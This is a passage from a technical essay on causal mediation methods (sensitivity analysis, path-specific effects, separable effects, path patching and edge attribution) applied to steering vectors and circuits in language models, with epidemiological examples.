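Kumaran and colleagues state two assumptions: that there is no unmeasured confounding between steering and abstention, and that steering precedes confidence, which precedes abstention. The first holds because they set the steering strength themselves. They do not list the absence of confounding between confidence (the mediator) and abstention (the outcome). Sequential ignorability requires this too, and controlling the treatment doesn't guarantee it.

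Kumaran and colleagues say that comparing each question with its own unsteered run controls for stable properties of the question. The comparison removes differences in starting confidence from M₁, but a property of the question can still affect both how far steering moves confidence and whether the model abstains. They acknowledge this problem for question difficulty in the supplement, where they scored each question by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs and added the score to the regression. The confidence share was then 71.0%, or 70.5% when they used Gemma's own success rate instead.

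These checks address difficulty only as far as the scores measure it. The unsteered margin is a more obvious confounder. It affects how large a shift is required to change the model's decision, and probably also how far the model's probabilities can move.

### Multiplying two averages

Even without hidden causes, multiplying a₁ by b₁ can give the wrong answer. Suppose steering raises a mediator by 2 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest. Each unit of the mediator raises the output by 3, but only on the prompts where steering does not move the mediator.

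| | Effect of steering on M | Effect of one unit of M on Y | Effect through M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of prompts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half of prompts | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The product of the averages is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, but steering does not affect the output through M on any prompt. For effects that are linear in M, the general rule is

average of products = product of averages + covariance.

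Here the covariance between the two effects is −1.5, which exactly cancels the product. *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* (Glynn, 2012) shows that such methods can reverse the sign of an indirect effect or miss it, even when linear regressions estimate both component effects without bias. Splitting the cases into groups can help. In this example, calculating the product within each half gives the correct answer, zero.

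The interventional effect, which replaces each prompt's mediator value with a random draw, has the same weakness. In the table, a draw from the steered distribution of M is 1 higher on average than a draw from the unsteered one, and the draw does not depend on which prompts respond to M, so the interventional indirect effect is 1.5. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes that any measure of mediation should be zero when no individual has an indirect effect, and proves that the interventional effect can fail this test when the treatment changes a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. In the proof's example, which has a yes-or-no outcome, the interventional effect can come arbitrarily close to 0.25 even though nobody has an indirect effect.

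VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that such cases would be extremely unusual, because the treatment would have to change the mediator only in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Miles replies that excluding these cases requires an additional assumption. Complete separation may well be rare in networks too, but partial separation is enough to bias the product, and the effects of attention heads in GPT-2 varied widely between prompts.

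In the confidence study, a₁ and b₁ are both averages over questions. A question with an unsteered margin of 0.60 can lose 0.20 without changing the decision, while a small drop changes the decision on a question with a margin of 0.05. Their product will tend to overstate the mediated effect if steering moves confidence more on questions with large margins, and to understate it if steering moves confidence more on questions with small margins.

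### How the ρ analysis works

When researchers can't rule out a hidden cause, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is a sensitivity analysis. The version by Imai and colleagues starts from two linear regressions, where T is the treatment:

M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂,
Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃.

Under sequential ignorability, the average indirect effect is β₂γ. This model includes no interaction between treatment and mediator, so the pure and total indirect effects are equal. With an extra term κTM in the second equation, the pure indirect effect would be β₂γ and the total indirect effect would be β₂(γ + κ).

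The sensitivity parameter ρ is the correlation between the errors ε₂ and ε₃. A hidden cause that raises both the mediator and the outcome makes ρ positive, and one that raises the mediator but lowers the outcome makes it negative. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The data contain no information about ρ, because fitting the second regression makes its residuals uncorrelated with the mediator. If ρ could be anything between −1 and 1, the indirect effect could be any number.

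The analysis has five steps:

1. Regress the mediator on the treatment. Keep the slope β₂ and the standard deviation of the residuals, σ₂.
2. Regress the outcome on the treatment, without the mediator. Keep the standard deviation of the residuals, σ₁, and their correlation r with the residuals from step 1.
3. Choose a value of ρ and calculate

   indirect effect = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))].

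4. Repeat for other values of ρ. At ρ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary estimate, and at ρ = r it gives zero.
5. Judge whether a hidden cause could plausibly produce a correlation as strong as r.

Imai and colleagues applied this to the experiment in which students saw one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. The report about public order raised the importance that students gave to order by 0.674 points. The estimated indirect effect on tolerance of the Klan was −0.510, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.969 to −0.051, and it vanished at ρ = −0.68. Putting their published averages and standard deviations into the formula gives approximately these values:

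| ρ | Indirect effect on tolerance |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.69 |
| 0 | −0.51 |
| −0.3 | −0.34 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 |
| −0.68 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.23 |

Political ideology, the most obvious candidate for a hidden cause, would probably raise or lower both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan. That would make ρ positive and the true effect more negative than the estimate. Only a cause that raises one and lowers the other could remove the effect. The confidence interval includes zero when ρ is between −0.79 and −0.49, so a correlation of about −0.5 would be enough to make the sign of the effect uncertain.

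To make ρ easier to judge, Imai and colleagues relate it to the variance that a hidden cause explains:

ρ² = R²_M × R²_Y,

where R²_M and R²_Y are the shares of the leftover variance in the mediator and the outcome. Since 0.68² is about 0.46, a cause that explained equal shares of both would have to explain 68% of each. One that explained all of the leftover variance in the mediator would still have to explain 46% of it in the outcome. Imai and colleagues put this second threshold at 27.7%, which would correspond to a correlation of about −0.53 rather than −0.68.

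Other results are much more sensitive to hidden confounding. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* examines whether migration within Australia explains how bushfires affect the supply of doctors. For all three measures of bushfire exposure, the indirect effect fell to zero at a ρ of about 0.10. A hidden cause that explained 10% of the leftover variance in both the mediator and the outcome could produce a correlation of that size. The confidence intervals included zero even at ρ = 0, which assumes no hidden confounding.

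The method covers only hidden causes that come before the treatment, not variables that the treatment itself changes, such as exercise in the blood pressure tablet example. Its linear equations also fit some data badly, such as those from a trial of a job-search seminar in which many participants had the lowest possible depression score or the highest possible self-confidence score. Rene, Linero and Slate (2021) reanalysed this trial in *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data*. They replaced ρ with shifts in the average outcome, on either a linear or a logit scale, so that the sensitivity analysis does not depend on normally distributed errors.

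### Bounds and E-values

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, avoid a model of the hidden cause U. Their method uses two numbers, both risk ratios:

- RR_UY is the largest factor by which U can change the risk of the outcome among treated people with the same mediator value.
- RR_AU is the largest factor by which a value of U can be more common among treated than untreated people with the same mediator value.

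The second number can exceed 1 even when treatment is randomized. Suppose that steering and easy questions both raise a model's confidence, which is the mediator. Among runs with equal confidence, the steered ones will tend to involve harder questions, because steering offsets the effect of difficulty on confidence. Comparing runs with the same confidence therefore creates an association between steering and difficulty that was not there before.

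The two numbers combine into a bounding factor:

B = (RR_AU × RR_UY) / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1).

The true direct effect, as a risk ratio, is at least the estimate divided by B, and the true indirect effect is at most the estimate multiplied by B. Ding and VanderWeele illustrate this with genetic variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, possibly through smoking. The estimated direct effect was 1.72 and the indirect effect 1.03. If both sensitivity parameters were 2, B would be 4/3, so the direct effect would be at least 1.29 and the indirect effect at most 1.37. To explain away the direct effect, both parameters would have to exceed 1.72, and the larger would have to exceed 1.72 + √(1.72 × 0.72) = 2.83.

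A mediational E-value reduces this to one number, the strength that both associations would need if they were equally strong. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, reports an E-value of 1.92 for an indirect effect among women. A hidden cause could account for that whole effect if, after adjustment for the measured variables, it had risk ratios of about 1.92 with both the mediators and physical health. Risk ratios of about 1.67 could make the confidence interval include no effect. For men, the figures were 3.06 and 2.79. An E-value does not measure how likely such a cause is, so readers need to compare it with the strength of known causes.

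Risk ratios are awkward when the effect of interest is a difference in percentage points. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, derive a bound for differences in trials with a randomised treatment, which is also the situation in a steering experiment. At a given mediator value, the bias in the average outcome is at most

√(v(g − 1)).

Here v is the variance that the hidden cause produces in the expected outcome, and g is the largest factor by which learning the mediator value can raise the probability of any value of the hidden cause. If the hidden cause makes the probability of abstaining vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and g is 1.5, the bias is at most 7 percentage points. Estimating the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)) requires one correction for treated cases and another for untreated ones, so the error could reach 14 points if the same limits apply to both.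 For comparison, the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered Gemma's abstention rate by about 21 points from its unsteered level.

### A sensitivity analysis for the confidence study

Sensitivity analysis can't repair M₁, because the problem is how the mediator is defined, not a hidden cause. The first step would be to choose a mediator inside the network. In runs without the option to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues found that a linear readout of Gemma's activations just before the answer explained up to 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence, with the best result at layer 37. A researcher could steer at layer 30 and record the same readout at layer 37. Later layers could still change the answer, so the readout would not determine it by definition.

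The simplest outcome to use is the score of the abstention token minus the score of the best real answer. This difference is continuous, so it suits the linear ρ method better than a yes-or-no decision does. For the decision itself, Imai and colleagues point to a version of the method based on probit regression, which uses normally distributed errors instead of logistic ones.

Both regressions should include unsteered runs, which the published mediation model leaves out, and should control for the unsteered margin and question difficulty. The researcher would then calculate the indirect effect across a range of ρ. Because runs on the same question are not independent, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

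The unsteered margin can also serve as a benchmark for ρ. The researcher could leave the margin out of the regressions, measure the share of residual variance it explains in the readout and in the outcome, and convert those shares into a value of ρ. If the indirect effect vanished only at a much larger ρ, a hidden property of the questions would have to explain much more of that variance than the margin does to account for the result.

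This would still not account for components in layers 31 to 36. Steering at layer 30 changes them, and they can affect the output both through the readout and around it. Neither ρ nor the E-value covers variables that the treatment changes.

### When setting the mediator replaces the analysis

With access to Gemma's activations, a researcher can avoid these calculations. For each question, they can record the layer-37 readout in the unsteered run, restore that value in the steered run, and measure how much of the change in abstention remains. The part that disappears is the total indirect effect through the readout on that question, and neither hidden properties of the question nor the components in layers 31 to 36 bias it. For 500 questions and eight steering strengths, this takes 4,000 extra runs per steering layer, each producing a single token.

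The restored value must come from the same question, because multiplying average effects from two separate experiments can still mislead. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, likewise warn that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable is not enough to identify a causal mechanism.

Sensitivity analysis remains useful when researchers can record a mediator but not set it. Kumaran and colleagues could access GPT-4o only through an interface that returned token probabilities. They could change the instructions and measure the model's confidence, but not hold the model's internal state at an earlier value.

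## Several mediators and treatments that can be split

With one mediator, a treatment can reach the outcome only through the mediator or around it, so the only choice in dividing the total effect is whether to count the interaction as direct or indirect. A steering vector passes through many components that feed one another, so its effect can follow far more paths and be divided among them in far more ways. Some of the resulting quantities cannot be estimated from a population, however large the trial. One response is to ask whether the treatment itself has parts that work through different paths, which is close to the claim that two steering directions act through separate routes.

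### Four paths from alcohol to blood pressure

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) studies how heavy drinking raises blood pressure, using data on 1,275 men in Izhevsk, Russia. The two mediators are body mass index (BMI) and GGT, a liver enzyme. BMI affects GGT but not the reverse, which leaves four paths from drinking to blood pressure: through neither mediator, through BMI alone, through GGT alone, and through BMI and then GGT.

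To separate the four effects, we give each path its own dose, 0 or 1. Let

Y[d, b, g, s] = Y(d, BMI(b), GGT(g, BMI(s))),

where d is the dose on the direct path, b on the path through BMI alone, g on the path through GGT alone, and s on the path through both. Switching the paths on one at a time gives four effects:

- direct: Y[1,0,0,0] − Y[0,0,0,0]
- through BMI alone: Y[1,1,0,0] − Y[1,0,0,0]
- through GGT alone: Y[1,1,1,0] − Y[1,1,0,0]
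- through both: Y[1,1,1,1] − Y[1,1,1,0]

The four path effects add up to the total effect because the intermediate terms cancel. Any other order would also work, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, compared with two when there is one mediator. Each path's effect has eight versions, one for each setting of the other three doses, so there are 32 effects. With three mediators in sequence, there are 8 paths and 40,320 decompositions.

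Measuring each path with all the others switched off avoids choosing an order, but these four effects leave out the interactions and may not add up to the total. Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging each path's effect over all 24 orders, which gives a Shapley value from game theory, and reporting how much the effect varies between orders.

The choice of version hardly mattered in their data. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37). The direct effect was between 5.07 and 5.25 in all eight versions, and the effect through GGT alone was between 2.85 and 3.10. There was little evidence of an effect through BMI. The versions agree because the interactions were weak. We can't assume the same for a network, given the large interactions among attention heads in GPT-2. Daniel and colleagues also warn that GGT may reflect how much a man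 drank better than their yes-or-no measure of heavy drinking does, which would inflate GGT's share of the effect. A steering experiment avoids that problem because the researcher knows the exact dose.

Of the 32 effects, 24 depend on how strongly a man's BMI with heavy drinking is related to his BMI without it, which the data cannot show. These 24 are all eight versions of the effect through BMI alone, all eight versions of the effect through both mediators, and half the versions of the other two. In each case, b and s differ in at least one of the two terms, so the formula uses both BMI values for the same man. Daniel and colleagues had to assume the strength of the relation, and their results barely changed when they varied it from no relation to a perfect one.

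We can avoid the difficulty by asking a coarser question that counts the path through both mediators as part of BMI's effect. Then b and s always change together, and the study's assumptions are enough to estimate all three remaining effects. If the mediators do not affect each other, as with two attention heads in the same layer, there are only three paths, 12 effects and 6 decompositions, and we can identify all of them from the data.

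A complete decomposition is infeasible for a language model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a path can go through one head in each layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through the heads alone. But comparing the routes of two steering directions doesn't require an effect for each path.

### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

A path-specific effect is the effect carried by a chosen set of paths while all other paths keep their untreated values. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains the idea with a trial in which 1,249 unemployed people were invited to job-search workshops and 552 others were given a booklet. The workshops (A) may increase people's belief in their own abilities (L), help them find work (M), and improve their mental health (Y). L may also affect M and Y.

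Suppose we want only the effect along A → M → Y, in which the workshops help people find work without first raising their confidence. This is the average of

Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) − Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(0))),

where the arguments of Y are the treatment, L and M. Confidence has its untreated value, L(0), everywhere in the formula. If we instead want the whole effect through employment, we must include A → L → M → Y, and the first term becomes

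Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(1))).

Now M depends on the treated value of L, while Y depends directly on the untreated value.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness if the treatment reaches it along an active path and it has both an active path and a blocked path to the outcome. Exercise was a recanting witness in the blood pressure example because it affects stroke risk both directly and through blood pressure.

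Their example is AZT, an HIV drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines may affect survival. Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness here, because the question uses its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches in this model affect survival only through painkillers.

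A small network shows the arithmetic. Let u be the amount of steering, and let

L = u,
M = L,
Y = M + ML.

Steering reaches Y by two paths, L → M → Y and L → Y. To measure each path separately, we have to choose which value of L each reader receives:

| Value of L that M receives | Value of L that Y receives directly | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
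| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The path through M alone gives an effect of 1, the direct path alone gives 0, and both together give 2. The extra 1 is an interaction. The direct path seems to do nothing when measured alone, but blocking it in a fully steered run removes half the effect.

### Two populations that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues proved that when there is a recanting witness, even perfect experiments on every variable cannot generally identify the path-specific effect. Their proof uses two invented populations. Each has three equally common types of people, who differ in how the treatment changes L:

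| | Population 1: L untreated | Population 1: L treated | Population 2: L untreated | Population 2: L treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

M is a copy of L, and Y is 1 if L, M or a fair coin toss is 1. In both populations, L is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people, so every trial that sets the treatment, L, M or any combination of them gives the same results in both populations.

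Suppose M receives the treated value of L while Y receives the untreated value. In population 1, everyone has a 1 in one place or the other, so Y is 1 for everyone. In population 2, type 3 people have a 0 in both places and depend on the coin, so Y is 1 for only five sixths of people. Without treatment, Y is 1 for five sixths of people in both populations. The path-specific effect is therefore 17 percentage points in population 1 and zero in population 2, but no trial could show which population we have.

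The missing information is how L(0) and L(1) are related in the same person. Linear models are an exception because the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Avin and colleagues show that experiments are enough to identify the effect along a path when there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, if we accept the cross-world independence that Pearl's equations imply.

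Recanting witnesses are common in transformers. Many later components take each head's output as input, and the head becomes a recanting witness whenever a researcher wants the effect through some of those components but not others. Unlike in the trials, the researcher can observe both L(0) and L(1) by running the model with and without steering. The researcher can then replace L(1) with L(0) in the input to one component and leave L(1) in the input to another, which is the idea behind path patching. This makes the effect in every row of the small network's table directly measurable, though a model in ordinary use would never have two values of L at once.

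### Recent attempts to do without the missing information

Researchers who study people have to find other ways around the problem. In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) consider the case in which L is an unmeasured recanting witness for the whole effect through M. They use two measured proxies for L to estimate only the effect along A → M → Y, with L at its untreated value throughout.

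The proxy Z must be unrelated to M and Y once we know L and the treatment. The proxy W must be unrelated to the treatment, Z and M once we know L. Leaving out other measured characteristics, one version of the method has three steps:

1. Among untreated people, find a function of W and M whose average equals the average outcome at each combination of Z and M.
2. Among treated people, find a function of W alone whose average equals that of the function from step 1 at each value of Z.
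3. Average the function from step 2 over untreated people. The result estimates the mixed outcome.

The proxies, which a patching experiment doesn't need, must also vary enough to capture the differences in L. If L has five categories, for example, W and Z generally need at least five each. With such proxies the method can handle a hidden variable, but it still assumes cross-world independence, so it doesn't settle the dispute over mixed outcomes.

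Nabi and Benkeser try to remove the mixed outcomes themselves. They imagine a marker S, fixed before treatment, that shows whether a yes-or-no mediator would occur without treatment. Their example is a vaccine that might cause myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), with infection as the mediator. S is 1 for people who would catch the infection if unvaccinated. The average mixed outcome then becomes

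E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] · P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] · P(S = 0).

Each term on the right involves one treatment and one fixed value of the mediator. Suppose 30% of people have S = 1, and the risk of myocarditis after vaccination is 40 per million in that group with infection and 10 per million in the rest without infection. The average risk is then 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 per million.

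The marker S must meet two strict conditions. Nobody with S = 0 may become infected, vaccinated or not, and everyone with S = 1 must become infected if unvaccinated. Together they imply that the vaccine never causes an infection. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that these conditions are plausible in most settings. In a network, however, M(0) itself can serve as the marker, because we can measure it on every prompt by running the network without steering. The formula holds with this marker even if steering switches a feature on for some prompts and off for others.

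### Splitting the treatment

The separable effects approach divides the treatment instead of fixing the mediator. Robins and Richardson developed the idea in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), from a story Pearl told in defence of mixed outcomes. In the story, smoking raises blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack. Suppose nicotine affects this risk only by raising blood pressure, while the other chemicals in cigarettes affect it without changing blood pressure. Then the effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes.

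Let A be smoking, N nicotine and O the other chemicals. In the data, everyone who smokes gets both and everyone else gets neither, so A = N = O. The average outcome with nicotine-free cigarettes is

E[Y(N = 0, O = 1)] = Σₘ E[Y | O = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | N = 0)

= Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | A = 0).

The first line holds because N affects Y only through M and O does not affect M, provided nothing else confounds these relationships. The second line replaces each component with smoking itself, since the three always occur together in the data. The result is the usual mediation formula, but without the assumption of cross-world independence. It predicts the outcome of a real experiment, so a trial could prove it wrong once nicotine-free cigarettes exist.

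The isolation condition here is that nicotine acts only through blood pressure and the other chemicals never act through it. This condition cannot be tested with the trial data, because nobody received one component without the other. Nabi and Benkeser think it is useful to have to state the split, because doing so shows whether the effect has any practical meaning. They find the approach more credible for some treatments, such as vaccines whose ingredients have different functions, than for others.

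The choice of split matters more when there is a third variable. Suppose smoking causes inflammation (L), which raises both blood pressure and heart attack risk. Robins and Richardson distinguish three cases by which component causes the inflammation. For illustration, say smoking raises the share of people with inflammation from 20% to 60%, and smokers' heart attack risk is 6% with inflammation and 2% without it, whatever their blood pressure.

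| Cause of the inflammation | Share with inflammation on nicotine-free cigarettes | Heart attack risk on nicotine-free cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine only | 20%, as in non-smokers | 2.8% |
| Other chemicals only | 60%, as in smokers | 4.4% |
| Both | Unknown | Unknown |

All three rows are compatible with the same data on smokers and non-smokers. The two components act through separate routes only if nicotine alone causes inflammation. If the other chemicals cause it, they also raise blood pressure, so the routes overlap, though we can still calculate the effect of removing nicotine. If both components cause it, inflammation is a recanting witness that splitting the treatment does not remove. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser later showed that separable effects and the older path-specific effects correspond closely except when there is a recanting witness.

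Some treatments are also hard to split. Robins and Richardson imagine that nicotine is the only harmful chemical in cigarettes but acts in two places, on cells in the neck that control blood pressure and on the arteries of the heart. Removing nicotine would block both mechanisms. They suggest, half seriously, putting a tiny cage around the neck cells to trap a chemically marked form of nicotine from cigarettes but let through the nicotine that, in their example, the body makes itself. A critic could say that the direct effect has no meaning without such a device, but we could instead conclude that nobody has invented the device yet.

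### Steering directions as parts of a change of prompt

Steering closely parallels the nicotine example. Changing a prompt from harmless to harmful is like smoking a whole cigarette, since it changes many things in the residual stream at once. Two steering directions, v and w, may be separate components of that change. They have separate routes if v acts only through its own mediators and w never acts through them, which is the isolation condition. Here the researcher can test the condition by running the model with v alone, w alone, both or neither.

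Let d be the change that the new prompt makes in the stream at some layer, and suppose d = v + w, with the steering strengths included in v and w. If the isolation condition holds, and M stands for the mediators on v's route, two experiments should agree:

- adding w to the original prompt's stream
- running the changed prompt with M returned to its original value.

In both runs, M has its original value and everything else responds as it would to the changed prompt. The equivalent for smoking would be to compare a nicotine-free cigarette with an ordinary one smoked while blood pressure is held at its non-smoking value. Doctors may one day be able to test the nicotine-free cigarette, but holding blood pressure fixed would be much harder.

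The comparison is necessary because any change can be split in infinitely many ways. Nicotine and tar are different substances whatever their effects, but a vector has no natural parts. Suppose M is the first coordinate of the stream, the bypass B is the second, and Y = M + B + MB. The new prompt changes the stream from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Y rises from 0 to 3. Running the changed prompt with M returned to 0 gives Y = 1. Four possible splits give these results:

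| v | w | Does w change M? | Y with w alone | Do the two experiments agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | No | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | No | 0.5 | No |
| (1.2, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.6) | Yes | 0.28 | No |
| (0.75, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.6) | Yes | 1 | Yes |

The two parts of the split act through separate pathways only in the top row. In the next row, w acts only through the bypass, but v acts through both M and the bypass. The vectors (1.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.6) are perpendicular, yet each acts through both M and the bypass. The bottom row shows that agreement on the output can be a coincidence, so the researcher should also check whether w changes M and repeat the comparison on many prompts.

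The parallel is less exact in real models. For two prompts with the same number of tokens, copying the whole stream at one layer from one run to the other reproduces the full effect of changing the prompt on later layers. But the change in the stream, d, differs across token positions, whereas a steering vector is usually the same at every position, so two vectors v and w will leave a remainder, d − v − w. If adding both vectors has a different effect from changing the prompt, the remainder probably matters, and v and w do not fully account for the change. They could still act through separate routes, because that does not depend on what they add up to.

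Steering directions are usually found by taking a difference of means, which also makes a clean split less likely because the difference may contain several components that act through different causal pathways. A refusal direction found this way could be more like a whole cigarette, with its mix of components, than like nicotine alone.

A single direction can also act in two places, as nicotine does in the neck and the heart. If two attention heads respond to exactly the same direction, splitting the vector into smaller vectors cannot separate their effects, but the researcher can subtract the vector from one head's input and leave it in the other's. This blocks only arrows that leave the treatment, which here is the steering vector. Avin and colleagues showed that every path-specific effect without a recanting witness is equivalent to an effect of this type. Finer questions about what happens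 after a head responds require sending different values of that head's output to different downstream components.

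## Path patching from a steering direction to the output

Activation patching shows how much of a steering effect depends on one component, but not which later components use that component's output. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another and leaves every other connection alone. Repeating the test for many connections maps the route from the steering vector to the output, and researchers can compare the maps for two vectors.

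### Testing one connection

Call the component that writes to the residual stream the sender, and a later component that reads from the stream the receiver. For a steering vector, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt without steering and save what every component writes to the stream. Also save the output measure, such as the score of "I" minus the score of "Sure".
2. Run the model on the same prompt with the vector added and save the same values.
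3. Choose a sender and a receiver. Subtract what the sender writes in the unsteered run from what it writes in the steered run, and call the difference δ.
4. Start a new unsteered run. When it reaches the receiver, add δ to the receiver's input only. Every other component reads the stream without δ.
5. Let the receiver compute its output from the altered input, and let everything after it respond as usual.
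6. Record how far the output measure has moved from its value in the first run.

The injection point can also be a sender, in which case δ is the steering vector times its strength. A receiver can be the final output step or just one of an attention head's three inputs. The queries and keys together determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them.

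Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to choose the correct one of two names when completing a sentence. They compared runs on two prompts, rather than a steered and an unsteered run, and worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that directly raise the correct name's score. They then patched the paths into those heads' queries and found four earlier heads that make the later ones attend less to the repeated name. Further rounds of path patching led to the 26-head circuit for this task.

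Their version differs from the steps above in one respect. It holds all the other attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLP blocks between sender and receiver, so any influence that passes through an MLP block counts as direct. In the steps above, each MLP block is a component with its own connections. Either choice is legitimate, but a paper has to state which it uses because the same head can have a different direct effect under each.

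A small network shows what the procedure measures. Steering adds u to the stream, with u = 1 in the steered run and 0 otherwise. A head A and an MLP block B respond:

A = 2u,
B = max(0, u + A − 1),
Y = u + A + B.

The output Y is 0 without steering and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 with it. Four connections end at B or at the output and start at the injection point or at A:

| Connection | Rise in Y when added to an unsteered run | Fall in Y when removed from a steered run |
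|---|---|---|
| Injection point to output | 1 | 1 |
| A to output | 2 | 2 |
| Injection point to B | 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | 2 |

The numbered steps produce the values in the middle column. For the last column, the researcher starts from a steered run and subtracts δ from the receiver's input. The connection from the injection point to B appears to have no effect in the first test because B writes nothing until its input exceeds 1. The two columns differ because of an interaction, as the pure and total indirect effects do, so both tests are worth running.

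### From connections to whole routes

Even if A is strongly connected to B and B to the output, the steering effect may not travel from A through B to the output, because B may pass on something it received from elsewhere. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended path patching to any set of complete paths, so the method can measure path-specific effects.

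Path patching makes a separate copy of each component for every component that reads from it. In the small network, A has two readers, so one copy of A feeds B and another feeds the output. The researcher can then steer the input to one copy and not the other. This network has four paths from the injection point to the output. A language model has far too many paths to test one by one, but a single test can cover a large set of them.

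Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first applied path patching to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads help the model predict "athan". Researchers had a simple explanation in which one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the mark to find what came next. The team tested this explanation in a two-layer transformer by feeding unrelated text into every path through the induction heads that the explanation did not mention. The explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. Adding further paths, including some for longer repeated phrases, raised this to 73.5%.

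### Replacing exact tests with gradients

Exact path patching needs a separate run for every connection and prompt. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between heads, MLP blocks, input and output (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Cheng and colleagues' study of refusal steering used 358 responses each for the difference-of-means vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. Testing every connection after the steering layer on all 358 responses would take about 3.1 million runs in Gemma and 70 million in Qwen.

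Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let g be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input, which gives the change in the measure per small change in each coordinate of that input. The estimated effect of a connection is

score = δ · g.

Two ordinary runs give δ for every sender, and one backward pass gives g for every receiver, so the number of passes through the model no longer grows with the number of connections.

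The estimate assumes that the output measure changes at a constant rate as the receiver's input changes. In the small network, B's slope is zero in the unsteered run, so both connections into B get a score of zero even though B adds 2 to the steered output. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known failure, in which a gradient taken at a single flat point underestimates the effect of an important connection.

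Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs, a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). For steering, the intermediate points are runs at partial strength:

score = δ · (average of g over T steering strengths between zero and full strength).

Cheng and colleagues used ten strengths. In the small network, B's slope is 0 up to one third of full strength and 1 after that, so its average slope is 2/3. The connection from the injection point to B therefore scores 2/3, and the connection from A to B scores 4/3. Both scores lie between the two exact values in the table, and they add up to 2, B's total contribution.

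These estimates are useful for finding candidate connections, but they can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared single-gradient scores with exact ones and found an R² of only 0.27. EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried. On the name task, however, connections chosen by either gradient method reproduced only about 60% of GPT-2's performance, while those chosen by exact patching soon passed 80%.

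The choice of approximation can even matter more than the choice of task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total score constant from layer to layer. Overlap was the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If one group maps v with one method and another group maps w with the other, the maps could look quite different even if both vectors use the same route.

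### Three refusal vectors and their circuits

Cheng and colleagues used this approach to compare three ways of building a refusal vector in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first vector was the usual difference of means. They trained the second to make responses with the desired behaviour more likely, and the third to make those responses more likely than responses without it. All three vectors worked at the same layer, and the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

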